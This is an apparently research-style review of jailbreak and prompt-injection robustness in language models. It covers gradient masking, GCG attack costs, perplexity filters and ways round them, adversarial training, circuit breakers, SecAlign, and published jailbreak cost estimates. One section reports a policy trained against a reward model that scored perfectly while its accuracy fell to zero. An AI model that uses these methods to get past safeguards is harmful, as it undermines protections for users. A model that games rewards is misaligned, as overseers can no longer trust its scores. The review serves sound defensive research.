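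The problem persists. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe masking in a recent defence and cut its accuracy from 62 to 11 per cent on one dataset. Claims to have broken a defence need checking too, as an earlier version of their own report contained wrong results because a bug had let the attack make changes ten times larger than the rules allowed.

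### Warning signs on images and on text

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack failed because of masking rather than because the model is robust. Some of these signs apply to text better than others.

1. One-step attacks beat attacks that take many steps. This carries over, since a longer run that keeps its best result should never do worse than a shorter one.

2. Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. An attacker who holds the weights can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so should do at least as well. Ehghaghi and colleagues' results on Qwen3-4B fit this pattern, since the attack that rewrites the request did far better than GCG. But gradients are unreliable for text on every model, so the gap points to a weak attack without implicating any defence. A rewriter can also change the whole request, while GCG normally adds only a suffix, so part of the gap may come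 from that freedom.

3. Attacks with no limit on the change fail to reach 100 per cent. As *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains, an unlimited attacker can simply swap in a picture of something else. Even a limit of 0.5 per pixel lets the attacker turn any picture solid grey, yet the designers of the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40 per cent accuracy at that limit, on a task where guessing gets 10 per cent. This sign mostly fails to carry over. Nothing guarantees that any text at all will make a given aligned model comply.

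4. Random sampling finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack missed. This carries over directly, but only in one direction. If random suffixes work where the optimiser failed, the optimiser is weak. If they don't, working suffixes may just be too rare to hit by chance.

5. A larger allowed change doesn't raise the success rate. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this pattern in a classifier of marked ballots, where the results of a gradient attack went up and down as the limit grew. Other ballot classifiers in the study gave gradients of zero. The cause was numerical error in models that had become almost perfectly confident, which nobody had intended as a defence.

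For text, the obvious counterpart of a larger change is a longer suffix. The fifth sign needs some care here, because an image attacker with a limit of 8 can still make a change of 4, while a text attacker who must add exactly 100 tokens can't add only 50.

### A reward model that "resists optimization entirely"

That detail matters for a recent claim of robustness. A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, and developers use the scores to train language models to reason. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, took eight flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems and optimised extra tokens to raise their scores on three such models. These are the best average scores they reached:

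| Tokens added | Skywork-1.5B | Skywork-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.355 |
| 50 | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 |

Qwen's score fell, and Tiwari and colleagues conclude that it "resists optimization entirely". They suggest this is because Qwen gives a solution the score of its worst step, and raising the score of one step lowers the scores of others.

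A search that can return its starting point should never finish with a lower score, so a fall like this would reveal a fault. Pintor and colleagues found one such fault in the four most widely used libraries of attack code, where projected gradient descent returned the last point it reached even if an earlier one was better. But that doesn't explain the Qwen result, because the scores are the best ones reached and the unmodified solution doesn't seem to have been an option. Each run optimises a fixed number of tokens, every position must hold something from the vocabulary, and Tiwari and colleagues describe no empty token. It could be that every possible insertion lowers the score and that 0.355 is the best that one token can do.

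The fall doesn't prove that the optimiser was broken, but it isn't good evidence of resistance either, because it is the net effect of inserting stray text into a solution, which can lower the score, and optimising that text, which may raise it. The Skywork-1.5B run with 100 tokens began at 0.11, less than half the score of the unmodified solutions, and then rose to 0.95. If Qwen's run also began far below its baseline, 0.437 might be a considerable improvement on its starting score.

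Optimised tokens should be compared with the same number of random tokens, and Tiwari and colleagues come close to doing this. They measured the volume under the reward surface around each kind. For Qwen with 100 tokens, the volume was 1.570 around the optimised tokens and 0.421 around the random ones, so optimisation apparently helped. With one token, both volumes were 1.420, so the optimised token looks no better than a random one.

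The search may also be weak. It uses the same kind of noisy token mixture as GBDA, which did much worse than a more careful relaxation in Geisler and colleagues' comparison. And when a score is the minimum over several steps, its gradient comes only from the lowest-scoring step. The feature that Tiwari and colleagues credit with protecting Qwen may therefore be masking the gradient. One could test this with a smooth approximation to the minimum, much as BPDA approximates rounding. For a single token, one could try the entire vocabulary. Geisler and colleagues' attack also avoids the problem of the missing starting point, because it gives each position a weight and removes the token when that weight falls to zero.

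The strongest evidence against the claim comes from another experiment in the same paper. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model to maximise Qwen's score, and within 100 training steps the score reached 1.0 while the model's accuracy dropped to zero. The model had learned to reply with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This shows that optimisation can find worthless answers with top scores, but not that inserting 100 tokens could give a flawed solution a high score, since the language model could write the whole answer.

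### Where text differs from images

Gradient masking is caused by a defence, but text is discrete even when a model has no defence. Once Athalye and colleagues bypassed a rounding step, they could attack an ordinary classifier with gradients that worked. Removing a chatbot's alignment training doesn't help an attacker in the same way, because the input is still discrete. GBDA usually failed even against GPT-2, which had no safety training to remove.

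The trick that defeated rounding in image defences has also been available for text. PEZ is in effect BPDA, with the identity function replacing the rounding to real tokens in the gradient computation, but it did very poorly in the 2023 competition on planted outputs.

This is probably because the identity is a poor approximation when rounding moves the input a long way. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised a single embedding that keeps a reasoning model from finishing its answer. With the attack, the model reached its 4,000-token limit on all 50 mathematics problems tested, compared with 2 per cent of them without it. When they rounded the embedding to that of the nearest real token, the loss typically returned to its level before optimisation.

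Thermometer encoding, one of the seven masked defences from 2018, offers some support for the analogy. It turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so that a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, which makes the classifier's input as discrete as text. An attack designed for these discrete inputs left the classifier with 50 per cent accuracy, but BPDA reduced it to zero. Gradient attacks can therefore work on discrete inputs, and a purpose-built discrete attack can make a defence look much more robust than it is. The analogy is limited because tokens lack the order of thermometer codes, in which neighbouring codes stand for nearly the same brightness. Two tokens that are close in embedding space may have quite different effects on the reply.

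On the handwritten digits, the separation between pixel values protected the classifier because the attacker wasn't allowed to move a pixel far enough to reach the next level. An attacker writing a suffix may use any token, however distant. The gaps between tokens therefore don't limit the attacker's options. They only make the good ones harder to find, which is closer to masking than to robustness.

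Better text attacks may well exist, but the evidence for them has to come from experiments on text. Geisler and colleagues provided some by running gradient descent on mixtures of tokens. Their attack did slightly better on Vicuna than GCG, which succeeded on 83 per cent of prompts in the same time. Earlier attempts at this approach had mostly failed against aligned models, which could easily have looked like a limit of the approach.

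The image record establishes that competent people who test their own defences often stop too early, even when they know the danger. Nasr and colleagues reported much the same in 2025 for twelve defences of language models. The image record is weaker evidence about whether a stronger search exists. Image attackers already knew that gradient descent reliably breaks an undefended classifier, so when it failed against a defended one, they had good reason to look for what had gone wrong. In early 2023 no text attack was reliable enough, even on unaligned models, for its failure to be surprising.

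## The case that a costly search is itself protection

The researchers who re-tested image defences thought a hard search gave only an illusion of safety, because the adversarial input still existed. Security engineers often count the difficulty itself as protection. A maker of safes promises only that opening one will take longer than a burglar has. By the same reasoning, an attacker who lacks the resources to find a working suffix can't use it, even if it exists.

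Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) made this case for language models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, soon after GCG appeared. They estimate that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more compute than attacks on images, which can succeed after a single gradient computation. Filters and preprocessing had failed on images because a simple optimiser could get past the defence and fool the classifier at the same time. Text optimisers were so weak that they might not manage both, so the same defences could be more useful for text.

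Jain and colleagues therefore suggest limiting a simulated attacker by the number of model evaluations. Image researchers instead limit how much the attacker can change a picture, so that a person wouldn't notice, but nobody inspects a chatbot's input that way. Jain and colleagues also want tests to concentrate on attackers who can't see the model's weights or its filters. They point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID already owe much of their security to secret parameters.

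A search that takes a lot of compute also hinders defenders, because adversarial training needs fresh attacks at every training step. An attack on an image model can be made in fewer than ten gradient steps, but a single GCG suffix can take hours. Jain and colleagues therefore had to train on attacks written by people, and optimised attacks still succeeded about 95 per cent of the time.

### The cost of one GCG run

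The 256,000 trials in a standard GCG run (500 steps of 512) each take one forward pass through the model. By a common approximation, which Ehghaghi and colleagues also use, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With 7 billion parameters and about 100 tokens of request and suffix, the whole run costs

$$256{,}000 \times 2 \times (7\times 10^{9}) \times 100 \approx 3.6\times 10^{17}\ \text{operations}$$

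A data-centre GPU that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second finishes this in about an hour. Each step also needs one gradient, which takes roughly as much compute as three forward passes and adds less than 1 per cent to the total.

A failed run can cost as much as a successful one, or more. *TRACE* (2026) allows for this by dividing the average amount spent per request, $\bar b$, by the success rate:

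$$\hat c = \frac{\bar b}{\mathrm{ASR}}$$

If every run takes the full hour and one in four succeeds, each success takes four GPU-hours on average. The ordinary success rate leaves this out. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that it counts a success on the first query the same as one that used up the whole budget. But $\hat c$ is an average over requests, so it can mislead an attacker who needs one particular answer, which may come at once or never.

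### Perplexity filtering

A language model can measure how much like gibberish a suffix is. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when the model finds the tokens of a text improbable. For a prompt of $n$ tokens,

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

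Suppose a filter accepts a 20-token suffix only if its perplexity is at most 1,000. The suffix must then have a probability of at least $1{,}000^{-20}$, or $10^{-60}$. The probabilities of all 20-token suffixes add up to 1, so at most $10^{60}$ of them can pass. With a vocabulary of 32,000, that is at most about one in $10^{30}$ of the possible suffixes, so a suffix of random tokens will almost never pass. Still, that leaves up to $10^{60}$ suffixes, and nobody knows how many of them work.

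Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set, so the filter would catch the suffix and not the request. One version scored the whole prompt, and the other scored it in stretches of ten tokens. Across five open chatbots, both versions caught essentially every GCG suffix. They also rejected about 6 and 9 per cent of harmless prompts, respectively, which Jain and colleagues consider too many for a filter used alone.

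The more interesting test was an adaptive attack. Jain and colleagues gave GCG a combined loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

where the second term rewards low perplexity. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, nearly all suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter but only 20 per cent passed the one that scores short stretches. With larger values, the attack did no better than sending the bare request. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens helped, but even then only 32 per cent passed the stricter filter. An image optimiser would have been expected to solve such a combined problem quickly.

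Another defence had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the chatbot saw it. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79 to 5 per cent, the same as with no attack. The quality of ordinary answers also dropped by about 10 per cent. An attacker with the paraphraser's weights could get around this defence. When Llama 2 did the paraphrasing, GCG found a prompt that made it return a ten-token adversarial string exactly.

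### Attacks built for the filter

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, suspected that the adaptive attack had failed because it was a poor attack. They made fluency a requirement instead of adding it to the loss. At each step, their version of GCG considers only swaps that pass the filter, so the optimiser no longer has to trade fluency against the jailbreak objective.

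They also wanted to compare attacks at equal fluency, which is hard when each target model scores its own prompts. So they scored prompts with a bigram model, which uses counts from a trillion tokens of text to estimate how probable each token is after the one before it. Their filter checks every run of eight tokens and accepts 99.9 per cent of natural text. They adapted five attacks to this filter and ran them on 300 harmful requests against ten open models.

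| Attack | How it searches | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Hand-written template plus random token swaps | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | Swaps shortlisted by gradient | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search with a language model's help | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Extends the prompt with tokens the target finds likely | 10% | 9% | 10% |

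(The paper gives 9 per cent as GCG's average with the filter and no adaptation, but its ten results average about 1 per cent.)

The filter seemed almost perfect against unchanged PRS and GCG attacks. Adapting them to the filter restored most of their success, and both still outperformed the three attacks designed to produce fluent text. The comparison is fair on fluency but less so on compute. Boreiko and colleagues report how many operations each attack used, but they kept each attack's own stopping rule, so the attacks didn't all use the same amount.

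The filter still gave some protection. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it cut the success rate of PRS from 82 to 63 per cent and that of GCG from 36 to 24 per cent. With a stricter threshold that rejects 5 per cent of natural text, PRS hardly got above 25 per cent on the same model. Jain and colleagues' filters rejected roughly 5 per cent or more of harmless prompts, so the 82 per cent in the table doesn't show that PRS would have beaten them as easily. But stricter filters also reject more ordinary text, and even the lenient one rejected 29 per cent of the test requests after translation into German and 69 per cent after translation into Finnish.

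The most useful experiment for judging how much compute the search takes compares the bigram filter with one that uses Llama 2's own perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues ran PRS on 50 requests, adapting it to each filter. The times below assume the same GPU as before.

| Defence | Success rate | Median operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $3.4\times10^{16}$ | 6 minutes |
| Bigram filter | 62% | $5.2\times10^{16}$ | 9 minutes |
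| Llama 2's own perplexity | 62% | $2.3\times10^{17}$ | 39 minutes |

The two filters stopped the same share of attacks, but the search took more than four times as much compute against the second, because the attacker has to run the model to check whether each candidate passes. Boreiko and colleagues think this makes the second filter the worse choice for research. A test with a fixed budget might stop too early and overstate the filter's robustness, creating what they call a "false sense of system robustness".

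Jain and colleagues could answer that 39 minutes is better than nine. *TRACE* scores a defence by dividing the cost per successful attack against it by the cost against the undefended model. Using medians in place of averages, the bigram filter scores about 2 and the filter that Boreiko and colleagues warn against scores about 10, which makes the latter a much better defence on this measure. The two groups judge the same numbers differently because they are asking different questions.

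### Existence and cost

One question is whether a working input exists. The share $V$ of requests for which one does is a property of the model and its filters, and it stays the same however clever or rich the attacker is. The other question is what it costs a given attacker to find one. Let $\mathcal{K}_a$ be the attacks that people know how to run with access level $a$, such as full weights or replies only. The vulnerability to an attacker who can spend $b$ per request is then

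$$V_a(b) = \max_{A\in\mathcal{K}_a,\ \mathrm{cost}(A)\le b}\ \mathrm{ASR}(A) \;\le\; V$$

A cost argument only needs a defence to make $V_a(b)$ small, which is possible even while $V$ stays close to 1. Most of the image-defence papers in the previous section made a stronger claim, because they reported accuracy against any allowed change to the picture. A successful attack that took little computation was therefore enough to refute them.

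The maximum has to cover only known attacks. If it included every possible program, one of them would print the right suffix for each request with almost no computation. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack that takes no operations, and that PRS already starts from templates and suffixes without anyone having counted the work of making them. They argue that developers soon patch whatever becomes public. That is plausible for a hosted chatbot but much less so for open weights that people have already downloaded.

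The difficulty of finding an attack protects a model less than a password protects an account. Once one person has found a universal suffix, everyone else can copy it, whereas guessing one person's password doesn't help with the next account.

### Hours of computing and cryptographic hardness

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, rather than how much effort it takes to break. They accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as it does in cryptography. But they don't think a defence is secure in that way if breaking it takes "a few days of GPU time" or 24 hours on a cluster of GPUs.

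A 128-bit key has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values. If the GPU in the earlier calculation could test one key per operation, trying them all would take about $10^{17}$ years. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender. The filter based on Llama 2's own perplexity multiplied the attacker's computing by 6.8, less than the eightfold increase from three extra bits.

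Like the weaker case, however, cryptography relies on an inference from failed attacks. Nobody has proved that the standard ciphers are hard to break. People trust them because capable attackers have tried for decades and failed. That inference is good because the attackers were strong and the margin is huge. The text optimisers of 2023 were weak and new, and Jain and colleagues wrote that this weakness might change rapidly, or might not. They left open whether anyone could prove a minimum budget for an attack and whether much better optimisers were possible. If such optimisers were possible, language models would be in much the same position as image classifiers.

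Better search methods have since reduced the compute needed for a successful attack. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new search programs and ran them with $3\times10^{17}$ operations per attack, about as many as the standard GCG run uses. The new programs succeeded in 80 per cent of attacks on an open safety filter from OpenAI, compared with 48 per cent for the best earlier method. If every attack uses its full budget, each success takes 40 per cent less compute, with no change to the filter.

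A search that takes a few GPU-hours per request could still deter someone who wants to send thousands of different requests and has no universal suffix. It would hardly deter someone who badly needs a single answer, and developers worry most about that person when the request concerns a weapon.

### The cheapest attack sets the price

Ehghaghi and colleagues count search effort as protection and think developers should aim to make even the least demanding attack require too much computing for realistic attackers. Their own measurements show that this is hard. They measured the average computing an attack needed to break half the requests on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. GCG needed 20 times as much on the larger model, but ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much and still broke 94 per cent of requests on that model within ten tries.

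At $10^{14}$ operations a second, the templates reached the halfway mark on the larger model after about a quarter of a second of computing per request. A developer who measured only GCG would have reported a twentyfold gain in security, but that gain would have made little difference to an attacker with a list of templates.

Attackers can also run the search on a smaller model, which takes less compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, a newer model 16 times as large. The suffixes worked on 15 per cent of requests, and running the search longer didn't raise this much. So a model's size and secrecy stop most of these copied suffixes, but finding the ones that get through takes only the compute needed to search on the small model.

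### Budgets and access levels

If the compute an attack requires is part of the protection, anyone who claims that a model is robust must state the attacker's compute budget and level of access. For example, suppose a report states that attacks with access to the weights and $3.6\times10^{17}$ operations per request broke 10 per cent of requests. Others can check that claim, and can overturn it with a better attack that uses the same compute. Readers can also judge whether the attackers they fear have that much compute, which they can't do if they are told only that GCG failed.

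*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds its argument this way. The developer asks a red team to attack its system by trying to get harmful requests answered. It plots how many requests each member gets answered against the time spent, then adjusts the curves for other obstacles, such as account bans. The aim is to show that expected harm stays below a threshold, which can be true even if jailbreaks exist.

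Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak. In mid-2026, the research group FAR.AI tested commercial models through their paid interfaces, with no access to weights. It drew 1,000 random combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques and looked for universal jailbreaks, combinations that work on at least 75 per cent of the requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding one cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one in any single field would cost at least $14,200, if one exists.

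When 1,000 random draws all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, since $0.997^{1000}\approx 0.05$. The $14,200 bound follows from this reasoning, so it applies to an attacker who draws at random from the same pool with the same tools. It is the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology on the two weaker models, which suggests that it depends more on the size of the search than on the strength of any one model.

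A more skilled attacker would need to try fewer combinations on the weaker models. When an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations by hand, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 63 and 18 of the 1,000 random ones. The red-teamer found none on the other two models. But Timm and colleagues did not test any attack that searches against the live model, such as GCG, and they expect these attacks to be particularly effective where fixed ones stop working.

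## The case that some models have become harder to attack

FAR.AI tried the same 1,000 combinations of jailbreak techniques on four commercial models, and found universal jailbreaks for two of them and none for the other two. Weak attacks alone could explain low success rates on all four models, but not this difference between them, so something about the models must differ.

That difference may still be narrow. The success rate of an attack $A$ on a model $m$ is a product of two shares:

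$$\mathrm{ASR}(A,m) = V_m \times q_{A,m}$$

Here $V_m$ is the model's true vulnerability, written $V$ in the earlier formulas, and $q_{A,m}$ is the share of the breakable requests on which attack $A$ finds a working input. Training that lowers $V_m$ removes working inputs, but if it lowers only $q_{A,m}$, those inputs remain and a different attack may find them.

### Attacks inside the training loop

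Jain and colleagues had to train on attacks written by people because optimised suffixes took too long to make. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, put the time at 20 minutes per suffix for GCG on a model with 7 billion parameters. Their training method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts and improving them little by little as the model changes. It repeats these steps 500 times:

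1. Draw eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. Run five GCG steps on each, against the current model.
3. Update the model to resist the improved prompts.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool, so that the prompts stay varied.

The update combines three losses. Two of them concern the attack prompt $x$ and its target text $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - p(t\mid x)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

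The first loss makes the attacker's target less likely. It is 2.3 when the target has a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.1. The second loss makes a fixed refusal more likely. The third is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

Making 4,000 suffixes from scratch would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours, whereas the whole training run took 128. But each place in the pool received only about 110 GCG steps on average, compared with 500 in a standard attack.

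GCG succeeded on 5.9 per cent of test cases against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8 per cent against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. GCG's loss on the R2D2 model stayed high no matter how long the attack ran. Mazeika and colleagues report that R2D2 helped against every attack they tried. It helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a language model rewrites the request.

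### Disrupting the representation of harmful answers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models against harmful output rather than particular attacks. Many prompts might lead to a harmful answer, but they argue that the model has to represent that answer internally whichever prompt was used. A defence that disrupts this representation shouldn't need to anticipate the prompt.

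Their method compares the model's internal vectors $r_{\text{new}}$ with those of a frozen copy of the original, $r_{\text{orig}}$, on the same text:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos(r_{\text{orig}}, r_{\text{new}})\right) + c_r\,\lVert r_{\text{orig}} - r_{\text{new}}\rVert_2$$

The first term applies to harmful texts and the second to harmless ones, whose vectors should not change. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the original vector is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6, and training keeps turning the new vector until it points along (0, 1). ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so training turns the vector no further. A model whose vectors have turned this way tends to refuse or produce nonsense.

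A well-aligned model rarely reaches those harmful states, because it refuses first. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the harmful requests from much of the training data and kept only the harmful answers.

They tested the result with no attack and with nine attacks they had not trained against. The prefilling and input embedding attacks matter most because neither searches over tokens. A prefilling attack writes the first words of the model's reply, and an embedding attack runs gradient descent on the input vectors without converting them to real text. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded in some of these tests.

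| Attack | Mistral | R2D2 (Mistral) | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| TAP (transferred) | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
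| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The R2D2 column suggests that its training mostly lowered $q$ for GCG. TAP broke 68.7 per cent of requests, so $V$ was at least that high, and GCG found a working input for at most 11 per cent of the breakable requests (7.8 divided by 68.7), compared with at least 89 per cent on ordinary Mistral. So $q$ fell by a factor of nearly eight or more, while $V$ fell by less than a third, if at all. R2D2 may have removed the inputs that GCG looks for, if some of the breakable requests have a working rewrite but no working suffix. But black-box attacks did far better than a white-box one, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, and a stronger search later broke R2D2.

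Circuit breakers held up much more evenly across attacks. No text attack succeeded on more than 23.3 per cent of requests on Mistral or 7.5 per cent on Llama 3, and general ability fell by less than 1 per cent. Zou and colleagues also ran 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent on images shown to a multimodal model, and circuit breakers cut its compliance by 84 per cent. However, the share of ordinary chats that Llama 3 refused rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent.

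These results did not hold up. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and succeeded every time, and Nasr and colleagues later broke the defence with text. If the results had held up, they would have been hard to attribute to weak text search, because gradient attacks on continuous inputs had mostly failed too.

### Ignoring instructions in untrusted data

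In a prompt injection, the user is honest and a third party plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. One defense is to train the model to obey the user and treat everything else as data. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Meta-SecAlign* by improving an earlier method called SecAlign.

Both recipes put untrusted material in a separate type of message. Each training example contains a user's instruction and some data, with an unrelated instruction inserted into the data. Training then compares two answers, a preferred one $a$ that does what the user asked and a rejected one $b$ that follows the inserted instruction:

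$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(G_a - G_b)}\right), \qquad G_y = \ln p_{\text{now}}(y) - \ln p_{\text{start}}(y)$$

$G$ measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began, and the constant $\beta$ scales the difference between $G$ for the preferred answer and $G$ for the rejected one. The loss falls as this difference grows.

SecAlign always inserted the fake instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned the shortcut of ignoring the last instruction in any message. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents, no injection succeeded against a SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. But that version completed only 6.2 per cent of its tasks, down from 59.8 per cent, and it is very hard to hijack an agent that completes so few tasks. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the fake instructions at the start and takes the example answers from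 the model itself instead of from an old dataset. Trained this way, the same Llama model completed 84.5 per cent of the tasks, and 1.9 per cent of injections succeeded.

On the AlpacaFarm benchmark, the measured benefit of the Meta-SecAlign defence depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Against injections from a fixed set of techniques, the defence cut the success rate on the 70-billion-parameter model from 95.7 to 0.5 per cent. When GCG optimised a suffix against the defended model, the success rate was 47.1 per cent, compared with 98.1 per cent without the defence. The model therefore appears almost 200 times as robust when tested with the fixed attacks, but only about twice as robust when tested with GCG. On an 8-billion-parameter model, GCG's success rate fell further, from 87.0 to 20.7 per cent.

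A factor of two is still a real change, because the comparison used the same attack on both sides. Chen and colleagues claim better resistance than SecAlign with little loss of usefulness, but they say that strong adaptive attacks still succeed.

### Size and training compute

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* tests whether models become more robust as they grow, using classifiers built from two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, that range from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Classifiers are convenient because an attack has clearly succeeded when the label flips.

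Size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 per cent of the time. On spam, however, GCG did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about fifty times smaller. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within six families of chatbots. They found large differences between families, which they attributed to how developers trained the models.

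Adversarial training helped models of every size. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to the training pool, and five rounds cut GCG's success rate on several tasks from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute.

Training against suffixes also protected the models against BEAST, a different and weaker suffix attack. When the attack string was placed 90 per cent of the way through the prompt, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When it was placed at the very start, no model was reliably protected. As with SecAlign, the protection these models learned depended partly on where the attack appeared.

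The trade between attack and defence follows a rough power law. To keep the attack success rate at 2 per cent on the spam task, the attacker's compute has to grow as

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

with $s$ below 1 for every model size tested. If $s$ were 0.5, a developer who did 100 times as much adversarial training would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. That favours the attacker, but it also means that the training makes attacks more expensive. The larger models demanded more attack compute for a given amount of training, which is why defence might win eventually if the trend continues.

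### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning alone makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they tested.

Most of these tasks have a clear right answer. In one, the model gets a mathematics problem and a passage it is told to ignore. The attacker writes the passage and tries to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the passage with worked examples of the wrong behaviour. In another attack, a language model had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. For a given amount of attacker effort, the success rate generally fell towards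 zero as the target model reasoned for longer.

A third attack optimised embeddings by gradient descent. Without a limit on their length, a few embedding vectors soon succeeded almost every time. Once the length was limited, more reasoning helped the defence on nearly every task, but Zaremba and colleagues were less confident that this attack was as strong as it could be. The token-forcing loss depends on the text before the target, and a reasoning model writes a different chain of thought on each run, so the attack used chains sampled in advance as a rough substitute. Part of the measured gain could therefore be a form of gradient masking, although masking can't explain the gains against the worked examples, since that attack uses no gradients.

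Requests for harmful help were an exception. The attacking language model got a relevant answer within a few attempts, no matter how long o1 reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguity in the policy than to weakness in the model. An attacker can remove the stated harmful purpose from a question, and the policy may then allow an answer that is still useful for that purpose. More reasoning helps a model apply clear rules, but it can't settle whether an ambiguous policy forbids such an answer.

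They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the testers reused 80 prompts that had worked at other levels, 36 per cent succeeded at the lowest level and 19 per cent at the highest. The gain is modest, but the testers could change tactics freely.

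Some of the benefit depends on keeping the reasoning hidden. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer, but that the effect reverses if the attacker has access to the intermediate steps. Reasoning also does not make up for a weak vision system. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning did not help Claude classify attacked pictures when it relied on descriptions from a vision model without adversarial training.

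### Hours of expert effort

The best evidence that doesn't depend on an optimiser comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 frontier systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. An attack counted only if it got the system to comply with a high share of the requests it was trained to refuse.

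The expert needed 10 minutes to attack one system, using a weakness that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. People aren't limited to a suffix, a loss function or a fixed budget of steps, so it's much harder to attribute this increase to a poor search.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so $V$ stayed high, but finding a working input took more effort. Two measurements are also weak evidence of a trend, and AISI doesn't name the systems. The first measured time was so short because a known technique still worked, so part of the fortyfold increase may come from developers fixing public jailbreaks.

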